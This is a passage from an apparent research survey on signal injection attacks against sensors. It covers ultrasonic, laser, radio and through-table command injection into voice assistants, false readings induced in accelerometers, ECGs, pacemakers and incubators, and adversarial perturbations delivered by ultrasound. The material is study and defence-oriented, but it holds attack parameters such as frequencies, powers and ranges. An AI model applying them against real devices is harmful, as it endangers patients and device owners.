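$$V_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sqrt2}{2}\,\mu\, V_{\text{in}}^2\, \left|H_2\left(f_c,\, -(f_c - f_m)\right)\right|,$$

where $\mu$ is the depth of modulation and $H_2$ replaces the constant $A_2$ with a function of two frequencies. The square of the input voltage remains. Their measurements on the phone mostly agreed. At inputs of 0.4 and 0.6 volts, the output rose in proportion to $\mu$, as the formula requires. At 0.2 volts, however, the output stayed near zero until $\mu$ reached about 0.8, and the highest voltages produced clipping and strong overtones. They concluded that an accurate prediction may need terms of higher order.

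The cubic term can be left out of the two-tone case because the lowest frequency it can make from 38 and 40 kHz is 36 kHz, which the filter removes. The fourth-order term, however, adds to the tone at 2 kHz and creates another at 4 kHz. Both contributions grow with the fourth power of the input amplitude, so doubling the amplitude of the ultrasound multiplies them by 16, and a term that is negligible in a quiet test can matter in a loud attack. Hard clipping does not fit the model either, because it has no effect below a limit and stops the output from growing above it.

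Some components also have memory. A capacitor holds charge from one moment to the next, and together with a diode it can follow the outline of a modulated signal, as in a simple radio. The vibrating element of a gyroscope builds up motion over many cycles when sound matches its resonant frequency. With such components, an early filter may reduce the false signal by more or less than the 120 dB in the example. A late filter still fails, because the false signal already lies in the band the filter has to pass.

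## Laboratory measurements on single sensors and their parts

The theory explains how a false signal can arise, but researchers have to measure the coefficients that determine its size. In a bench test, they send a known signal to one component and compare its output with what a correct sensor would report. They have found false readings this way in microphones, accelerometers, temperature circuits, cameras and a robot's fingertip. The frequency and power needed to cause them differed widely, sometimes between models from the same manufacturer.

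### Ultrasound at a microphone

Engineers already knew that amplifiers distort, but Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was still unknown whether microphones do. To find out, they generated a 2 kHz tone on a phone, used a signal generator to impose it on a 20 kHz carrier, and played the result through an ultrasonic loudspeaker at two microphones. One was a MEMS microphone, and the other was an electret microphone from a headphone, an older type that works in much the same way. The MEMS microphone's board had a preamplifier, so they measured the signal before it reached the preamplifier.

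The loudspeaker's signal had a 20 kHz carrier and sidebands at 18 and 22 kHz. The output of both microphones also contained a 2 kHz tone, as the square law predicts, although the electret microphone's output was weaker. Some of the distortion therefore arises before the preamplifier, where no filter on the circuit board can prevent it. The test does not prove that the membrane is responsible, because both types of microphone usually contain a transistor or a small amplifier. Zhang and colleagues published spectra but no value for $A_2$, so nobody can use the result to calculate the power an attack would need. The lower sideband was within the range that a microphone circuit is meant to pass, so the test signal was not entirely out-of-band. For a voice that occupies 6 kHz, the carrier has to be above 26 kHz to keep the whole signal above 20 kHz.

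Speech contains many tones at once, and distortion could have garbled them. Zhang and colleagues took a synthetic recording of the word "Hey" and measured how far its mel features were from those of two recordings made on a Samsung phone, one of the word played aloud and one of the word on a 25 kHz carrier. The distance was 3.1 for the audible version and 7.6 for the ultrasonic one. Recognisers usually accept anything below 8, so the ultrasonic copy was usable but much poorer, at least for this one word.

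In 2017 a separate group, Nirupam Roy, Haitham Hassanieh and Romit Roy Choudhury, reported the same effect in *BackDoor*. Their ultrasonic tones left an audible-frequency signal in the recordings of unmodified microphones. They proposed using the effect to send data to phones and to jam hidden microphones. The 2 kHz tone is therefore unlikely to have been a peculiarity of Zhang and colleagues' equipment.

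The carrier's frequency strongly affected what the microphone recorded. Zhang and colleagues placed a Nexus 7 tablet 10 cm from their loudspeaker, where the ultrasound reached 125 dB, and varied the frequency of a carrier modulated with a 400 Hz tone. (Sound levels in decibels are relative to a fixed pressure, roughly that of the quietest audible sound.) The tablet recorded the 400 Hz tone along with harmonics, which are tones at multiples of its frequency. A 24.1 kHz carrier produced the strongest tone with weak harmonics. Below 23 kHz, the harmonics at 800 and 1,200 Hz were stronger than the tone itself, and the tablet's assistant could no longer recognise commands. Above 39 kHz, both the loudspeaker and the tablet's microphone responded weakly, so this upper limit is partly due to the test equipment.

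These harmonics do not fit the square law, which produces an 800 Hz tone with at most a quarter of the amplitude of the 400 Hz tone, and no tone at 1,200 Hz. A 1,200 Hz tone requires either a fourth-order term or a second round of distortion later in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the audio processing circuits cause the harmonics, but did not measure those circuits separately.

Other devices had different ranges. An iPhone 4s accepted commands on carriers from 20 to 42 kHz, an iPhone 5s on only four frequencies, and a Nexus 5X on only one, 30.7 kHz. Two iPhone SEs with the same specification had nearly the same best carrier, 22.6 and 22.4 kHz. This suggests that the differences between models come more from hardware design than from variation in manufacturing, though two phones are a small sample. The range also depended on software, since Google Chrome's voice search and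 Apple's Siri had the same best carrier on one iPhone SE but accepted commands over different ranges.

### Sound at an accelerometer

A MEMS accelerometer contains a small mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the sensor works out the acceleration from its displacement. If the mass is $m$, the stiffness of the springs is $k$ and the displacement is $d$, the reading is

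$$a = -\frac{k d}{m}.$$

Anything else that moves the mass also registers as acceleration. Ordinary sound barely moves it, but at the mass's resonant frequency each pressure wave adds to the motion left by the previous ones.

In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues first tested how sound and true motion combine. They put an accelerometer on a platform that vibrated 70 times a second, and switched a tone on and off from a loudspeaker 10 cm above it. The tone was at the accelerometer's resonant frequency, 2.9 kHz. While it was on, the output was the sum of the platform's vibration and a vibration at 2.9 kHz. At this stage the sound adds to the true signal without distorting it, so a good filter could still separate the two.

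Such a filter should be easy to build. Most of the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues examined took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, so they could represent only vibrations below 750 Hz, and most resonated above 2.5 kHz. The sound still got through in two ways.

If the resonant frequency is too close to the filter's cutoff, some of the vibration reaches the converter and aliases. At 1,500 samples a second, a 5 kHz vibration appears as a 500 Hz vibration. A 4.5 kHz vibration completes exactly three cycles between samples, so every sample falls at the same point in the cycle and the output is constant.

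The other way depends on the amplifier, which designers choose to handle the largest acceleration that the sensor is specified to measure. A resonating mass can produce a larger signal, which saturates the amplifier. If the amplifier clips the wave unevenly, the resulting offset passes through the filter and appears as a steady acceleration.

Trippel and colleagues could tell aliasing from saturation by the output alone, because aliasing generally makes the readings fluctuate and saturation shifts their average. They bought two units each of 20 sensor models from five manufacturers and fixed them to a table in an acoustic isolation chamber. They played sound at about 110 dB, swept its frequency from 2 to 30 kHz in steps of 50 Hz, and took 256 readings at each step. They counted a model as affected if the spread or the average of its readings changed by at least 0.1 g (1 g is the acceleration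 due to gravity).

Of the 20 models, 17 were affected. Eleven gave both fluctuating and shifted readings, four gave only fluctuating readings and two gave only shifted ones. The remaining three showed no resonance in the range tested, though they might have one above 30 kHz. Both units of every model behaved the same way.

The false readings varied widely in size. The largest, on an Analog Devices sensor, was 7.9 g. Two automotive sensors from Murata reached 0.13 and 0.15 g, barely above the threshold, and Murata also made the three unaffected models. Trippel and colleagues noticed that most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the affected ones. They suggested that the size of the mechanical parts may matter, but did not test this by varying size alone.

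Trippel and colleagues also tried to control the false reading, by making each stationary sensor trace out the word "WALNUT" in its output. Where the attack relied on aliasing, the duration of control depended on how evenly the converter timed its samples. With accurate timing, they kept control for tens of seconds. The digital accelerometers had less regular timing, and control lasted only one or two seconds before the false signal drifted. This supports the theoretical point that irregular sampling weakens such attacks, and they based a proposed defence on this effect. Where the amplifier saturated, they could control the sensor indefinitely, because the offset was present before sampling and the timing made no difference.

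### Wiring as an antenna

A radio wave moves electric charge back and forth in any conductor it meets. A wire inside a device therefore picks up a small voltage, which is largest when the wave's frequency matches the wire's own resonance. For a simple straight antenna of length $L$, this happens when $L$ is about a quarter of the wavelength, or at the frequency

$$f \approx \frac{c}{4L},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, explain why this threatens sensors more than digital circuits. A digital circuit may need a change of a volt to turn a 0 into a 1, whereas a microphone's signal before amplification is about a millivolt. A weak transmitter can induce that much.

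They tested the antenna formula on real devices. In a Bluetooth headset, the conductor between the microphone and the amplifier was about 6 cm long, for which the formula predicts 1.25 GHz. The headset responded most strongly at 1.175 GHz. The formula failed on a sensor board with 15 cm wires attached. It predicts 500 MHz, but the peak was around 83 MHz, the frequency for an antenna six times as long. The components at either end of a wire change its resonance, so an attacker may have to find the resonant frequency by experiment. They did this for a webcam whose wiring they could not see, and found a peak between 820 and 840 MHz.

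Audio circuits cannot use an 800 MHz signal directly, so Foo Kune and colleagues put the audio on a radio carrier, which the amplifier's nonlinearity demodulated. A 440 Hz tone sent this way appeared in the recordings from all three devices. They also transmitted a piece of music. Shazam, a service that identifies songs from their spectrum, recognised it in the recordings from the webcam and the headset but not from the sensor board, whose primitive audio coding had changed the music's pitch and speed.

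Speech sent to microphones by radio was about as intelligible as speech sent by sound. Foo Kune and colleagues compared the two using the Speech Transmission Index, a standard scale from 0 to 1 that predicts how intelligible speech will be. The average score for a headset and two webcams was 0.72 by radio and 0.69 by sound from a laptop's loudspeakers. The radio signal bypasses the microphone's membrane and its mechanical limits, and radio's advantage was greatest at low frequencies.

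For distance, they used the standard formula for radio transmission in open space,

$$P_r = P_t G_t G_r \left(\frac{\lambda}{4\pi d}\right)^2,$$

where $P_t$ and $P_r$ are the transmitted and received power, $G_t$ and $G_r$ describe how well the two antennas work, $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $d$ is the distance. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power (the inverse-square law). For a transmitter of 100 milliwatts with a directional antenna, they calculated that an attacker could induce 10 millivolts in a poorly matched circuit from 11.2 metres. The measured ranges were 1 to 2 metres, using less than 100 milliwatts and simpler antennas. The longer figure ignores walls, reflections and everything else in a room.

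### Radio interference in medical sensors

An electrocardiogram (ECG) machine measures the heart's electrical activity through wires attached to the skin. When Foo Kune and colleagues transmitted signals above 1 MHz, the wires picked up more than 10 millivolts, ten times the heart's own signal. Nothing appeared on the machine's screen because its filters had removed the interference before the amplifier could demodulate it.

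The filter cannot remove interference at the frequencies of the heart signal, so an attacker can transmit at those frequencies without a carrier. Foo Kune and colleagues connected the ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood. They broadcast an imitation heartbeat from within 5 cm of two loose wires. After one or two minutes, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute.

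Next, they tested one pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, using an amplifier with an output of about 10 watts. Small circuits make poor antennas at such low frequencies, so this attack took over a hundred times the power of the microphone tests. A pacemaker normally stimulates the heart only when it detects no heartbeat, so a false heartbeat can make it stop pacing. The table gives the median of the largest distances at which each device stopped pacing.

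| Device | Device and wires in open air | Only wire tips in salt water |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Adapta (pacemaker) | 1.40 m | 0.03 m |
| Medtronic InSync Sentry | 1.57 m | 0.05 m |
| Boston Scientific Cognis 100-D | 1.34 m | no test |
| St. Jude Promote | 0.68 m | no test |

In the open air, the InSync Sentry also delivered a shock in response to a false fibrillation signal sent from 1.67 metres away. The other two defibrillators did not.

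The salt water approximates the human body. With only the tips of the wires submerged, the range fell from over a metre to a few centimetres. With the whole device submerged, pacing never stopped, although the readings still showed a weakened false signal. In a synthetic human with circulating salt water, the attack on the InSync Sentry worked from no more than 8 cm, in only two trials. The open-air results show the circuits were vulnerable but greatly overstate the danger to a patient.

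### From an alternating signal to a steady offset

A thermometer's output changes slowly, so a constant error is enough to falsify it, and an attacker does not need to send speech or a heartbeat. An amplifier can create this error from a plain radio tone by rectification, which converts an alternating signal to a constant one.

The transistors at an amplifier's input pass a current that rises exponentially with voltage. An alternating voltage goes up and down by the same amount, but each upward swing adds more current than the matching downward swing takes away. The average current therefore rises. Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, give the increase for a common type of transistor as

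$$\Delta I = \frac{I_C}{4}\left(\frac{V}{V_T}\right)^2,$$

where $I_C$ is the normal current, $V$ is the amplitude of the radio signal at the transistor and $V_T$ is 25.68 millivolts at 25 °C. A signal of 5 millivolts raises the current by 0.95%, and a signal of 10 millivolts by 3.8%. This is the constant term of the square-law model, with a coefficient that comes from the physics of the transistor. Since the power of a signal is also proportional to the square of its voltage, the offset should be proportional to the power received.

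To find out where the signal enters, Tu and colleagues built a temperature circuit from a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature, and a common amplifier chip. They fed radio signals into different points of the circuit through a wire, because they could not predict how much of a signal sent through the air would arrive at each point. The power was 32 milliwatts, and the frequency ranged from 10 MHz to 1.5 GHz in steps of 10 MHz.

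At certain frequencies, the false signal shifted the amplifier's output by a large constant amount, and the leftover alternating signal was weaker than the circuit's usual noise. A program would therefore read a stable, plausible temperature, with no added noise to reveal the attack. The false signal could enter through the sensor's wires or through power lines that the sensor shared with other parts. Shielding only the sensor cable would not block signals entering through the power lines.

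Some frequencies raised the circuit's temperature reading and others lowered it, probably because this type of amplifier responds to the difference between two inputs. The formula always gives an increase in current, but a larger increase at one input would raise the output, while a larger increase at the other would lower it. An attacker can therefore control the direction of the error through the frequency and its size through the power.

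Direct injection bypasses the air between transmitter and circuit, so Tu and colleagues repeated the attack remotely on complete equipment. Transmitting at 4 watts, they made an infant incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C from 1.9 metres away and cool it to 29 °C from 1 metre away, without setting off its temperature alarms.

### Cameras and robot fingertips

More recent work has applied radio interference to other sensors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, connected a camera sensor to a small Raspberry Pi computer and transmitted at 3 watts from 5 cm away. Coloured stripes appeared in the pictures at every frequency they tried from 25 to 100 MHz.

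The interference reached the camera mainly through the cable to the computer. This cable carries digital pixel values, and radio interference corrupted them even though they were digital. The stripes appear when whole rows of pixels go missing. Each pixel in a colour camera measures only red, green or blue, and software fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. If a row is missing, the software takes colours from the wrong neighbours.

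Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured the disturbance with the sensor covered in opaque material, so that the scene had no effect and any bright pixel had to be false. The median brightness rose only from 16.1 to 18.3, but the average maximum in a picture rose from 50.5 to 679.8. A small share of the pixels had become very wrong while most stayed close to normal, so a program that checked only a picture's typical brightness could miss the attack.

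The interference varied with the length of the cable and the angle of the antenna, but not with the temperature of the sensor. Cables of 30 and 75 cm picked up the most interference and a cable of 100 cm the least, so a shorter cable is not always safer. Three other sensor models were also affected. The stripes were barely noticeable below 2 watts and disappeared at a distance of 20 cm.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain the loss with distance by the inverse-square law, which holds only at some distance from an antenna. Wavelengths at these frequencies are between 3 and 12 metres, and all the measurements took place at a small fraction of that distance from the antenna, where the field behaves differently. A designer therefore cannot use them to estimate how much power an attack from across a room would need.

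In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) tested a robot fingertip that senses touch with Hall-effect sensors, which measure magnetic fields. In a typical design of this kind, pressure moves a small magnet, and the change in the field indicates the strength and direction of the force. The researchers pressed known weights onto the fingertip and held a radio probe less than 1 cm from it. They used 313 MHz, a resonant frequency they had found in an earlier sweep.

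Without interference, the measured force matched the true one almost exactly. With interference, the reading was on average 9.2 times too large, and individual readings varied widely (standard deviation 8.9). The measured direction was also unreliable, averaging 0.56 (standard deviation 0.44) on a scale where 1 is the correct direction and 0 is a right angle to it. The interference strongly disturbed the readings, but these results do not show that an attacker could choose the force that the robot would report.

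Kong and colleagues also trained a machine learning model on the fingertip's signals. The model's precision (the share of its answers that were right) and recall (the share of true cases it found) both fell from 0.95 to zero under interference. They attribute the drop to readings far outside anything in the training data. A simple limit on plausible forces might catch such readings, but Kong and colleagues did not test one.

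They describe the danger of a robot hand crushing what it is holding, but they examined this only in a computer simulation, in which the reported force suddenly fell to zero while the true grip was about 35 newtons. They argue that a robot would normally tighten its grip in response. But the fingertip on the bench mostly reported too much force, which would be more likely to make a robot loosen its grip. The bench result is therefore better evidence for the risk of dropping an object than for the risk of crushing it.

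### From a component to a complete device

A bench test can show that a physical signal can reach a sensor's output, and which component lets it through. A negative result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the frequencies, power and entry points tested. For instance, Xiao and colleagues note that attackers have so far exploited saturation in transducers and amplifiers, but expect saturation attacks to work on filters and converters too.

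Building a sensor into a product changes the measurements. Trippel and colleagues tested the same model of accelerometer on its own and inside two Samsung phones. Its resonant frequency was about 5.1 kHz alone and slightly higher in the phones, between 5.25 and 5.55 kHz. The largest false reading was 1.9 g for the sensor alone, 2 g in a Galaxy S5 and only 0.4 g in a Galaxy Note 3. An attacker could find the frequency by testing the bare sensor, but not how strong the effect would be in a product.

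The precision an attacker needs also depends on the software that receives the reading. Trippel and colleagues played a tone at a Fitbit, a wearable step counter, for about 40 minutes, and it recorded 2,100 steps without moving. Uncontrolled fluctuations were enough because a step counter detects repeated movement. To drive a toy car through a phone app that responds to tilt, they had to produce particular steady values, which they did by playing a sound file on the phone itself. Foo Kune and colleagues injected key presses into a headset by radio, and a bank's automated telephone line accepted them. This required clear tones at exact frequencies.

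These trials succeeded, but the component measurements alone could not have predicted that. A device may average its readings, compare them with another sensor or ignore values that change too fast, and tests of the sensor alone don't show this. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen observed in 2020 that most studies judged an attack by whether the system performed an action, without measuring how closely the injected signal matched the intended one. Their results are therefore hard to combine with component measurements. A clear 2 kHz tone at the output of a voice assistant's microphone shows that a signal can get into the circuit, but the assistant still has to detect its wake word, in some products match the owner's voice, and then recognise every important word in the command.

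## Trials on complete voice assistants

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues tested this whole sequence on 16 models of commercial device running seven speech recognition systems. The devices were phones, computers, an Amazon Echo smart speaker and an Audi car. Later researchers raised the range from under two metres to more than 100, and replaced airborne ultrasound with laser light or with vibrations in a table. Their distances are hard to compare, because one group counted a distance if the wake word worked half the time there, while another required three perfect transcripts in a row.

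### Ultrasonic commands at close range

Zhang and colleagues placed each device in front of an ultrasonic loudspeaker, in a laboratory with about 55 dB of background noise. If a device had several microphones, they aimed at the one that recovered the command best. In one test, a person switched the assistant on by hand, and the loudspeaker then played a command such as "Call 1234567890". In the other, the loudspeaker played only the wake word, such as "Hey Siri", to switch the assistant on. An attempt counted as a success only if the recogniser's text matched the words exactly. The table gives the greatest distance at which each test succeeded.

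| Device | Recogniser | Command (cm) | Wake word (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 | 110 |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 | 164 |
| iPad mini 4 | Siri | 91.6 | 50.5 |
| iPhone SE, first unit | Siri | 30 | 25 |
| iPhone SE, second unit | Siri | 21 | 24 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 | 12 |
| iPhone 5s | Siri | 7.5 | 10 |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 | 12 |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 |
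| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 | 165 |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 88 | 87 |
| Nexus 5X | Google Now | 6 | 11 |
| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 | 8 |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36.1 | 56.2 |
| Huawei Honor 7 | HiVoice | 13 | 14 |
| Audi Q3 | built-in | 10 | not applicable |

The Apple devices all used Siri, yet the iPhone 4s accepted a command from more than 40 times as far away as the iPhone 6s did. The phones ran different versions of Apple's operating system, which could explain some of the difference. Hardware probably mattered too, because results also varied among phones running the same version, 10.3.1. The first iPhone SE accepted commands from 30 cm and the iPhone 7 Plus from 18 cm, while the iPhone 6 Plus never transcribed one correctly.

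Changing the recogniser on one phone had a smaller effect. On the first iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm and Google Chrome's voice search from 16 cm. The two iPhone SEs differed by 9 cm with the same recogniser, so small differences in the table may mean little.

Zhang and colleagues write that the recognisers interpreted the commands correctly on all the tested hardware, but they list the iPhone 6 Plus as a failure in their results. They also recommend its microphone as an example of one that resists ultrasound well. They did not find out which part of the phone was responsible for the resistance, which was only partial because the wake word still worked from 2 cm.

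### Noise and the length of the command

Zhang and colleagues next played recorded background sounds to an Apple Watch, at levels typical of an office, a café and a street.

| Setting | Noise (dB) | "Hey Siri" | "Turn on airplane mode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 55–65 | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 65–75 | 100% | 80% |
| Street | 75–85 | 90% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to command length, because one wrong word makes the whole command fail. If errors in different words were independent, a 30% success rate for four words would mean that the Watch recognised each word 74% of the time. At that rate, a command to call a ten-digit number would succeed less than 4% of the time. But a real attacker may not need every word. They note that "airplane" alone might be enough to switch on airplane mode, whereas a phone number needs every digit.

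In a quieter test at 10 cm, the Watch recognised every command once the ultrasound exceeded about 106 dB, while the Galaxy S6 Edge needed about 114 dB. Under the square law, this 8 dB difference in the ultrasound becomes 16 dB in the recovered command. Some of the gap may come from differences between the recognisers rather than the microphones.

The bench equipment was too large for an attacker to carry past a victim. When Zhang and colleagues used a Galaxy phone as the transmitter, it controlled the Watch from only 2 cm away. Adding a small amplifier and ultrasonic transducer extended the range to 27 cm. At the lowest carrier frequencies, some of the sound fell below 20 kHz, so a listener could hear something like crickets.

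### Range and audibility

An attacker who is farther away has to transmit more loudly, and the attacker's loudspeaker then distorts enough for bystanders to hear the command. Ultrasound loses half its amplitude each time the distance doubles, so the loudspeaker has to produce twice the amplitude to keep the command equally strong at the microphone. By the square law, this makes the audible leak four times as strong, or 12 dB louder. Going from the 1.65 metres that Zhang and colleagues reached with the Echo to 7.3 metres would make the leak about 26 dB louder. The real increase would be larger, because air also absorbs ultrasound.

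Song and Mittal (2017), in a paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, reported high success rates against an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres. Roy and colleagues reported that this attack became partly audible at its longer range. They confirmed the problem in their own building by having five volunteers stand at marked spots and record how loud the leak from a loudspeaker seemed.

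In their 2018 trials at the University of Illinois, Roy and colleagues avoided most of the leak by dividing the signal among several loudspeakers. Suppose one loudspeaker plays only the carrier, and a second plays the voice $v$ multiplied by the carrier. Each distorts only its own signal. Leaving out constant factors, the audible parts of the two squares are

$$\cos^2(2\pi f_c t) \rightarrow \tfrac12, \qquad \left(v\cos(2\pi f_c t)\right)^2 \rightarrow \tfrac12 v^2.$$

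Squaring the carrier alone gives a constant, which makes no sound. Squaring the ultrasonic voice signal alone gives the voice multiplied by itself, but not the voice. The command arises only at the victim's microphone, which squares the sum of the two signals and so produces the product of carrier and voice.

At high power, bystanders could still hear the $v^2$ term. Roy and colleagues therefore split the voice into narrow frequency bands and sent each to a different group of loudspeakers. When a loudspeaker squares a narrow band, the audible part contains only the differences between frequencies inside the band, which are low frequencies to which the ear is insensitive. The researchers used a computer to choose band boundaries that kept the total leak as far below the threshold of hearing as possible.

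The array had 61 small loudspeakers and a total power of 6 watts. Thirty played six bands of the voice, and the other 31 played the carrier. Dividing the voice into bands lowered the leak from almost 5 dB above the threshold of hearing to between 5 and 10 dB below it.

Roy and colleagues sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to phones, in a laboratory and an open corridor, while six other loudspeakers played household and office noise. At 24 feet (7.3 metres), half the wake words activated the Echo. The corresponding ranges for an iPhone 5S and a Samsung S6 were 27 and 30 feet (8.2 and 9.1 metres). The range for complete commands was slightly shorter, because the researchers counted a command only if every word was right. More power extended the range, up to the amplifier's limit.

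These results also show that the short ranges in the 2017 table partly reflect the transmitter. Zhang and colleagues could not wake an iPhone 5s from more than 10 cm, but Roy and colleagues woke the same model from about 80 times that distance. Zhang's group had found only four carrier frequencies that worked on the phone, all below 30 kHz. Roy's group used 40 kHz, where Zhang's loudspeaker was weak. The transmitter may also partly explain the result for the iPhone 6 Plus, which an array like Roy's might have controlled.

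The Illinois attack worked inside a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but it failed when the doors and windows were closed because the walls and glass weakened the ultrasound too much. Roy and colleagues believe that more power would overcome this, but they did not test a stronger amplifier. They suggest that very strong ultrasound might also become audible through distortion in the air or in the listener's ear.

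### Commands carried by laser light

Glass blocks light much less than it blocks sound. Sugawara and colleagues used a modulated laser, which needed no ultrasonic carrier, so their attack did not depend on the microphone's nonlinearity.

Researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts separately to find out why it responds to light. The strongest signal came from the chip beside the membrane, where less than 0.1 milliwatts of light was enough to saturate the output. Light that strikes a semiconductor creates a current, and the chip amplified this current as if it were a signal from the membrane. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy removed this effect. Light aimed at the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate. The conversion from light to heat to movement that Xiao and colleagues describe therefore explains only part of the microphone's response.

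Sugawara and colleagues tested 17 devices by injecting four commands into each: asking the time, setting the volume to zero, ordering a laser pointer and opening a garage door. An attack at a given power and distance counted as successful only if the device transcribed all four correctly three times in a row. The researchers first found the lowest power that worked from 30 cm, using motorised mirrors to aim the beam. They then moved to long corridors with about 46 dB of noise and aimed by hand through a telephoto lens. The table gives a selection of the results, with a plus sign where the attack still worked at the end of the corridor.

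| Device | Lowest power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | 50+ m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | not tested | 10 m |
| Google Pixel 2 | 46 mW | not tested | 5 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | not tested | 5 m |

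The laser power needed depended on hardware here too. The Google Home and the Google Home Mini use the same assistant, but the Mini, which has cloth over its microphones, needed 32 times as much power. Software also made a difference. Facebook's Portal Mini supported two assistants, and with the laser on the same microphone, "Alexa" needed 1 mW and "Hey Portal" 6 mW. Facebook's assistant also repeatedly failed to recognise the word "laser", so Sugawara and colleagues left the command to order a laser pointer out of its test.

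The Google Home Mini's recognition rate dropped sharply beyond 20 metres. At 20 metres, it recognised 39 of 40 commands. At 25 metres, it still recognised the garage door command every time but never the command to order a laser pointer, and at 27 metres it recognised none of the commands.

Most of these tests pointed the microphone straight at the laser. In a more realistic test, Sugawara and colleagues stood a Google Home upright near a fourth-floor window and aimed from a bell tower 75 metres away. The 5 mW beam passed through the closed double-glazed window and reached the microphones on top of the device at an angle. The device accepted the command even though wind made the beam wobble.

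All 17 devices had more than one microphone, but the laser lit only one on each device. The commands still worked, so the assistants evidently did not reject signals picked up by a single microphone. The voice of a person in the room would normally reach all the microphones, so comparing their signals could have revealed the attack.

A visible laser leaves a spot that the owner may notice. An invisible infrared laser also controlled a Google Home, but Sugawara and colleagues tested it only from about 30 cm because of the danger to people's eyes.

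### Ultrasound through a table

An obstacle on a table can block both airborne ultrasound and a laser. SurfingAttack, which Qiben Yan and colleagues published in 2020, instead sent commands through the table to a phone lying on it, using ultrasonic vibrations. The phone's microphone recovered the command through the same nonlinearity as before. The attacker has to hide a transmitter under the table but can then leave.

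In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the table distorts the command as it travels through. In a thin plate, waves of different frequencies travel at different speeds, an effect called dispersion. In their approximation, speed grows with the square root of frequency, so a wave at 24 kHz travels about 7% faster than one at 21 kHz. Parts of the signal that start together therefore arrive at different times, which blurs the command.

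If a component at frequency $f$ travels at speed $v(f)$, it arrives after a delay of

$$\tau(f) = \frac{L}{v(f)},$$

where $L$ is the distance. In principle an attacker can correct for these delays in advance. This requires knowing $L$, which the researchers estimated from the sound of the phone being put down. Six microphones picked up the sound at slightly different times. On glass, the average error was under 2 cm at distances up to 60 cm, and on wood it grew to 20 cm at the longest distance tested, 140 cm. Since the exact speed depends on the material and thickness of the table, they trained a neural network to make the rest of the correction from recordings of sound passing through different materials.

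The researchers tested six phones, from an old Samsung S6 to a Samsung S24 and a Huawei Mate X6. With the correction, the median success rate was at least 89.8% for wake words and 82.8% for commands such as "turn on camera". They also ran SurfingAttack for comparison, and its median for wake words was at most 74%. Both attacks succeeded every time at distances up to 55 cm, so the correction only made a difference farther away. On five table materials, half the commands failed at 113 to 158 cm with the correction and at 45 to 110 cm with SurfingAttack.

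A thicker table weakened the attack. At the higher of two transmitter voltages, the success rate fell from 84% on a wooden board 10 mm thick to about 33% on one 20 mm thick. Noise had less effect, with an iPhone 13 at 50 cm accepting all the commands in the quietest condition and 82% in the loudest. Objects on the table made little difference to either attack, but they often blocked the airborne ultrasound used in Zhang and colleagues' attack from the same distance.

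The comparison probably favours the new attack. Liu and colleagues ran SurfingAttack themselves, and they trained their own method on recordings that included the same table materials as the tests. An attacker might do worse with an unfamiliar table. The team also used a 21 kHz carrier, so any part of the voice above 1 kHz put some of the transmitted signal below 20 kHz, where children and some adults might hear it.

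### Adversarial examples sent by ultrasound

All these attacks delivered ordinary speech. An attacker could also use ultrasound to alter what the assistant hears while its owner is speaking. VRifle (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) did this by combining ultrasound with adversarial examples. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes it as embedding adversarial perturbations in the user's own commands. Because the owner has already said the wake word, checking the speaker's voice at that stage would not stop the attack.

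The microphone's distortion is a greater problem here than for a spoken command. Suppose the owner says $x$ while the attacker transmits a perturbation $\delta$ on an ultrasonic carrier. The owner's voice passes through the microphone almost unchanged, and the perturbation comes out of the square law with an extra term. Apart from a constant, the recording is proportional to

$$x + k\left(\delta + \tfrac12\delta^2\right),$$

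where $k$ depends on the microphone and on the strength of the ultrasound. The extra term hardly affects a spoken command, but a perturbation has no words for the recogniser to pick out, and its effect depends on details that the extra term can spoil. The microphone also responds differently to different frequencies, which changes the perturbation further.

An attacker who optimised $\delta$ on digital files alone would therefore be optimising the wrong signal. The remedy is to put a model of the hardware, $G$, inside the optimisation:

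$$\ell\left(f(x+G(\delta)),\, y\right) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

The computer then looks for a perturbation that works after the distortion. Liu and colleagues' defence does the same in training, simulating the microphone's distortion each time it tests a perturbation. The result can only be as good as $G$, which differs between phone models. An attacker sending speech needs to know the microphone well enough to choose a carrier, while one sending a perturbation needs a fairly accurate model of the microphone and some access to the recogniser, or to one that behaves like it.

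### Newer devices and audio-language models

Many of the phones in these trials are now old. Ning and colleagues reproduced three ultrasonic attacks and tested them on nine newer devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Google Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. Two of the attacks came from Zhang's and Roy's groups, and the third, NUIT, uses sound at about 18 kHz. Ning and colleagues list all nine devices as compatible with all three attacks, which suggests that manufacturers had not removed the weakness.

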